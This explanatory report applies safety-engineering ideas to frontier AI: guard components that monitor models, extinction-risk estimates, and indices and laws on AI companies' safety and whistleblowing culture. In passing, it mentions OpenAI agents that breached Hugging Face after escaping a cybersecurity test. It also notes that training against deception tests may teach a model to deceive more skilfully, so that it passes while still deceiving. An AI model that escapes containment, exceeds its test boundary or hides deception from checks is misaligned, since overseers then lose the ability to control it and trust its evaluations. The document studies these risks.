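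Regulators also look at the process, including whether the people who verify a system are independent of those who built it. They have reason to look at the organisation too, because even a careful assurance case will leave out any hazard that staff were afraid to raise.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding an AI model with parts that engineers can understand. They write that relying on further training to keep the model safe "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". One such part is a guard, a relatively simple component that checks what the main system does and blocks anything outside safe limits. Operators protect a reactor this way, using a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow instead of a detailed picture of the core.

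These engineers also want assurance cases to record doubts as well as supporting evidence. Each doubt stays in the case until someone refutes it or openly accepts it as a remaining risk. This is meant to counter the habit of collecting only favourable evidence.

### A refinery engineer looks at extinction

A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer reached an even harsher verdict in December 2025, in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI warns that AI could cause human extinction, though the review gives only the engineer's views.

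Refineries sort risks by probability and consequence. At a well-run refinery, the highest risk managers routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person, about the same as an average American's risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission, but the crew know the danger and choose to go.

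The review then identifies the worst credible outcome, as engineers do, and concludes that it is human extinction. It puts the likelihood at 5% to 10%, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts. The physicist Arthur Compton had decided to leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The author guesses that an international ban on superintelligence and a huge investment in alignment research might together cut the risk by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Starting from 5%, even the larger cut leaves a risk of 50 in a million, about 17 times Compton's limit.

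These numbers are much less certain than a refinery's. The survey records opinions, and the review acknowledges that its figure covers the whole field rather than one project in one year. It also says that traditional risk assessment "mostly" fails for the long-term effects of AI smarter than humans. The review makes a more practical criticism that does not depend on the survey. Mature industries routinely tell decision-makers the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after every precaution, but the author knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate.

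The review also points out that the 3/n rule cannot handle hidden failures. A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver notices it, but a flat spare stays hidden until the driver needs it. Training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive more skilfully, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. Thousands of clean trials would then not show that the model had stopped deceiving.

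Khlaaf agrees that AI companies fall short of ordinary engineering standards, but rejects the focus on extinction. In September 2026 she told *Nature* that warnings of extinction were "fear-mongering", and that she worried far more about unreliable AI in settings where errors kill people. She told CNN the same month that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

Safety-critical engineers disagree about what makes a hazard credible. They plan for disasters that have not yet happened. Designers of a nuclear plant, for example, have to consider the largest credible tsunami. But they can reason about a tsunami from geology and physics, whereas the MIRI review acknowledges that the case for extinction depends largely on arguments about how intelligent minds would behave. Khlaaf is right that her profession does not normally accept this kind of evidence. That does not mean the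 probability of extinction is low enough to ignore, and safety engineering has no method of its own for settling that question. Bloomfield and Rushby take a middle position and would have companies analyse representative everyday risks alongside the worst cases.

The disagreement affects how each side would read the incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Khlaaf blames OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says talk of rogue machines is convenient for OpenAI because it makes the models look powerful and excuses the company. Her method suits a test well because a test has a known purpose and boundary. Better containment would be worth having whichever side is right about extinction. The MIRI author, however, doubts that limiting a superintelligent system's access to the world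 would reduce the danger much, and would prefer that nobody build one yet.

### What the companies can say in reply

A company should analyse the uses it advertises or sells, though it could object that nobody can list in advance all the hazards of a model that people use for almost anything. Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this objection, since the developer often does not know where its model will end up. It is a good reason not to demand a complete list, but Khlaaf never asked for one assessment to cover every conceivable task. A hospital that builds a product on someone else's model faces a real difficulty, because it knows the setting but not the model. The developer would have to state which general claims about the model it can support, and the hospital would have to analyse its own patients and staff.

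The objection that the old standards assume a fixed specification is harder to answer. Verification compares a system with a description of how it should work, and no such description exists for most of what a language model does. Khlaaf acknowledges that many established techniques do not transfer to machine learning. Guards avoid part of the problem, because engineers can specify what the model must never do without specifying everything it does. This works when a violation is easy to recognise, such as a connection to a forbidden network, but much less well for bad medical advice or subtle manipulation, where checking the answer may be as hard as producing it.

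AI companies now publish safety frameworks and some safety cases, which is progress because outsiders can criticise a written argument, as Khlaaf and Myers West did. But none of the corporate or national frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined in 2024 discussed how to turn hazards into explicit requirements or how to design a system that compensates for a weak component. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise, whereas an airline cannot drop its aircraft's certification requirements because a rival is moving faster. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense when AI and its competitors were advancing so quickly.

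## Which signs of safety culture can be checked, and what do they show?

Written promises are the easiest sign of safety culture to check, because anyone can read them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks, known as safety frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and a scale from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). One person scored the governance criteria, which include culture, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

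Three of the criteria concern culture, including "tone from the top" and "risk culture". For "tone from the top", the framework must show that the company is committed to managing risk. Four companies scored 50%, four scored 25% and four scored 10%. For "risk culture", the researchers looked for practices such as training and safety drills, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, because it promises regular drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. xAI scored 50%, partly for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

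The third criterion, "speak-up culture", covers whistleblowing procedures. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 both scored 90%, though SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic promises an anonymous channel to the officer in charge of its safety policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint is about that officer. Seven companies scored 10% or lower in the detailed results (eight according to the paper's text).

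Culture counts for only a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. A company that went from 0% to 100% on all three criteria would gain only 2.5 points overall, so Anthropic's first place, with 34%, is very weak evidence about its culture. The scores also cover only what a company has promised, which can differ from what it does. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation it had promised in its framework.

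### What happens to people who speak up

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. The grade for governance and accountability draws on four indicators: the company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, how good that policy is, and its reporting culture. Each expert decides how to weight the indicators, so the grade does not measure culture alone.

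Reporting culture comes closest to being checkable. The experts consider documented whistleblowing cases, leaks, departures linked to safety, and agreements that stop staff from criticising the company. David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI would count, but it came four months too late for this edition. The institute's standard of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence file contains no such survey from any of the nine companies.

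Most of the reported incidents are disputes, which are hard to interpret. Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that bars a former director from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. That is fairly direct evidence of how Meta treats critics. OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, but gave a different reason. A Google sales employee claimed that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager's behaviour towards clients, but the claim did not concern AI and a judge dismissed it. The institute found no reported incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and the experts disagreed about how to interpret this. Staff may have had nothing to report or been too frightened to speak up.

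The institute also rated each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, most of them taken from international standards, and gave zero wherever it had no information. The leading companies score well on which concerns staff may report and much worse on what happens after a report is made. Anthropic has the highest average but scored zero for acknowledging reports within seven days and for giving feedback within three months. All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their whistleblowing system works.

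Five companies appear in both assessments. In the table, the first three columns of scores come from Stelling and colleagues and the last two from the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 5.4 | C |
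| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 5.6 | C− |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 1.0 | F |

The two assessments disagree sharply about xAI and Google DeepMind. xAI came second of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored on the three culture criteria combined, but the institute's panel gave it an F for governance. Google DeepMind scored zero for speaking up because its safety framework doesn't cover the subject, although Google's code of conduct sets out reporting channels and prohibits retaliation. A company can therefore score high because of a few well-chosen sentences, or low only because it put its rules in another document. Missing information also affects the institute's ratings, since xAI did not return the 2026 questionnaire.

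Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people in the industry who want to report risks, campaigns for other companies to do the same. The ratings in its *AI Companies* credit only OpenAI with publishing a policy, apparently because they predate Anthropic's publication. OpenAI published its policy after revelations about agreements that restricted what departing staff could say. Publishing a policy at least allows outsiders to criticize it. For example, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint.

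AIWI would like companies to go further and publish results, such as how many reports they received, how many people complained of retaliation and what share of whistleblowers later left. None of the AI companies does this, though 54% of companies in a 2024 study of 70 Dutch firms published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

### What the law expects

The European Union has written safety culture into the code of practice that accompanies its AI Act. The code is voluntary, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not among the signatories. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's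 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Measure 8.3 of the safety chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture". It gives seven examples of what would indicate one:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can openly challenge decisions about risk.
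- The people who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find.
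- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

This is a better list than either index uses, because several items depend on what employees experience. The seven items are only examples, though. The code sets out conditions under which regulators will presume that a company complies with its measure on who is responsible for risk, but it sets none for culture. It does not specify what share of staff must feel comfortable, how many must answer the survey or who should run it. Companies must be able to show the EU's AI Office how they follow the code, but they need not publish their survey results, so outsiders may never see the most useful evidence.

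California's SB 53 is narrower and easier to enforce. It applies to developers that have begun training at least one model with 10²⁶ or more computing operations, with stricter rules for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. METR (2026) compares the law with the European code. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities and requires an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report. A court can establish whether the channel exists and whether the updates arrived, but would find it much harder to establish whether staff trust the channel.

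### What an inspector could see

Some of this evidence exists only inside the company. A 2024 proposal would require AI companies to undergo independent assessments of their safety culture, modeled on those in nuclear power. A January 2026 paper on auditing frontier AI companies uses a maturity ladder that ranks firms from pathological to generative.

An inspector with real access could pick a sample of internal reports and follow each one to its outcome. They could also look for launches that the company delayed because somebody objected, and interview staff they had chosen themselves. This would be much better evidence than a published framework, but harder to compare between companies, because placing a firm on the ladder requires judgement. Staff may also rehearse their answers, and an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

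The audits companies have promised so far are more limited. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for internal audit. They scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which promises an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". NASA might well have passed such a review before the Challenger launch, since Diane Vaughan found that its managers had followed every launch rule.

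According to Reuters, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. But those audits may test internal controls without checking whether staff dare to speak up.

### What a survey of employees can establish

AIWI has tried to reach employees without going through their employers. It worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The university's ethics board approved the questions. The survey covers what concerns employees have, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels exist for raising them. The core part takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten more.

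Every question is optional, including the employer's name, and AIWI advises people not to answer on a work device. Anonymity makes it hard to keep out impostors, so AIWI relies on how it recruits people, questions only insiders could answer, and checks for contradictory or suspicious responses. One of these checks uses data on how people move through the survey, which is hard to reconcile with AIWI's promise to collect no metadata.

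AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies. This removes one motive for dishonest answers, since respondents cannot raise or lower their employer's ranking. It also means that a regulator or job applicant cannot use the survey to find out which company has the better culture. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet. Its earlier interviews suggested that many insiders did not know about or understand their company's reporting system, and that some suspected it was a trap, but AIWI gives no figures for these findings.

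Even a well-designed survey is hard to interpret if few people answer. Suppose 100 of a company's 2,000 employees reply, and 40 of them say they fear retaliation. That is 40% of respondents, but the share of all employees who are afraid could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the other 1,900 are afraid, to 97%, if all of them are. The survey cannot narrow that range without an assumption about the people who did not reply.

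In general, if a fraction r of staff reply and a fraction p of those who reply say they are afraid, the true share lies between rp and rp + (1 − r). The width of that range, 1 − r, depends only on the response rate. If the 100 people were a random sample, the true share would probably lie between about 30% and 50%, but they chose to answer, so the usual margin of error does not apply. Staff with a grievance may be more likely to reply to a whistleblowing charity, while the most frightened may avoid it. Still, if the 40 people who said they were afraid were genuine employees answering honestly, a responsible company would want to know why they were afraid.

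The same arithmetic makes the Future of Life Institute's 70% standard more demanding than it looks. If 90% of respondents say that they can raise concerns without fear, at least 78% of all staff must have replied for the company to be sure it meets the standard. With the 37% response rate at the US aviation regulator's safety office, even unanimous agreement would not have shown that the standard was met. A company can get a higher response rate than an outside group because it has a list of its staff and can give them time to answer. It would probably be best for the company to supply the list and for an independent body to run the survey, keep the individual answers and publish the response rate with the results.

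### Does a good score predict safer conduct?

No published study appears to show that any of these indicators predicts safer conduct at an AI company. Stelling and colleagues treat the link between better frameworks and lower risk as an assumption. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture.

The most relevant evidence comes from other industries. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller. This supports the European code's preference for channels that staff use, and suggests that a company should not boast about receiving no complaints. But the study covers misconduct in general, and good management may explain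 both the higher number of reports and the lower number of lawsuits.

There are also too few AI companies to test the indicators well. With nine companies, a correlation between scores and later incidents would have to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. A study would need more than 130 companies to have a good chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the −0.24 between safety climate and later injuries. Signatories of the European code must report serious incidents to the AI Office, including major cybersecurity breaches within five days, but an honest company may report more of its incidents and so look less safe.

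Companies can also improve their scores without becoming safer. David Manheim's worry about box-ticking applies most clearly to "tone from the top", since a company can raise that score by adding a paragraph to its framework. But California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to make its promises vague. Between February and August 2025, xAI made its framework vaguer by changing several statements of what it "would" do to what it "may" do.

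Stelling and colleagues noticed that change by scoring both versions, which is also a reason to keep imperfect measures. Scores also make it harder for a company to claim that a practice is unrealistic when a competitor has already promised it. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each of the three culture criteria would score 72%, while the median score is under 20%. Even a company that is only ticking boxes can set up something useful, such as an anonymous channel that an employee later needs.

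Indicators deserve the most weight when a careless company would find them hard to fake. One is releasing former staff from agreements not to criticise the company, because they can then say what they like. Another is publishing independently checked figures on what happened to people who reported concerns.
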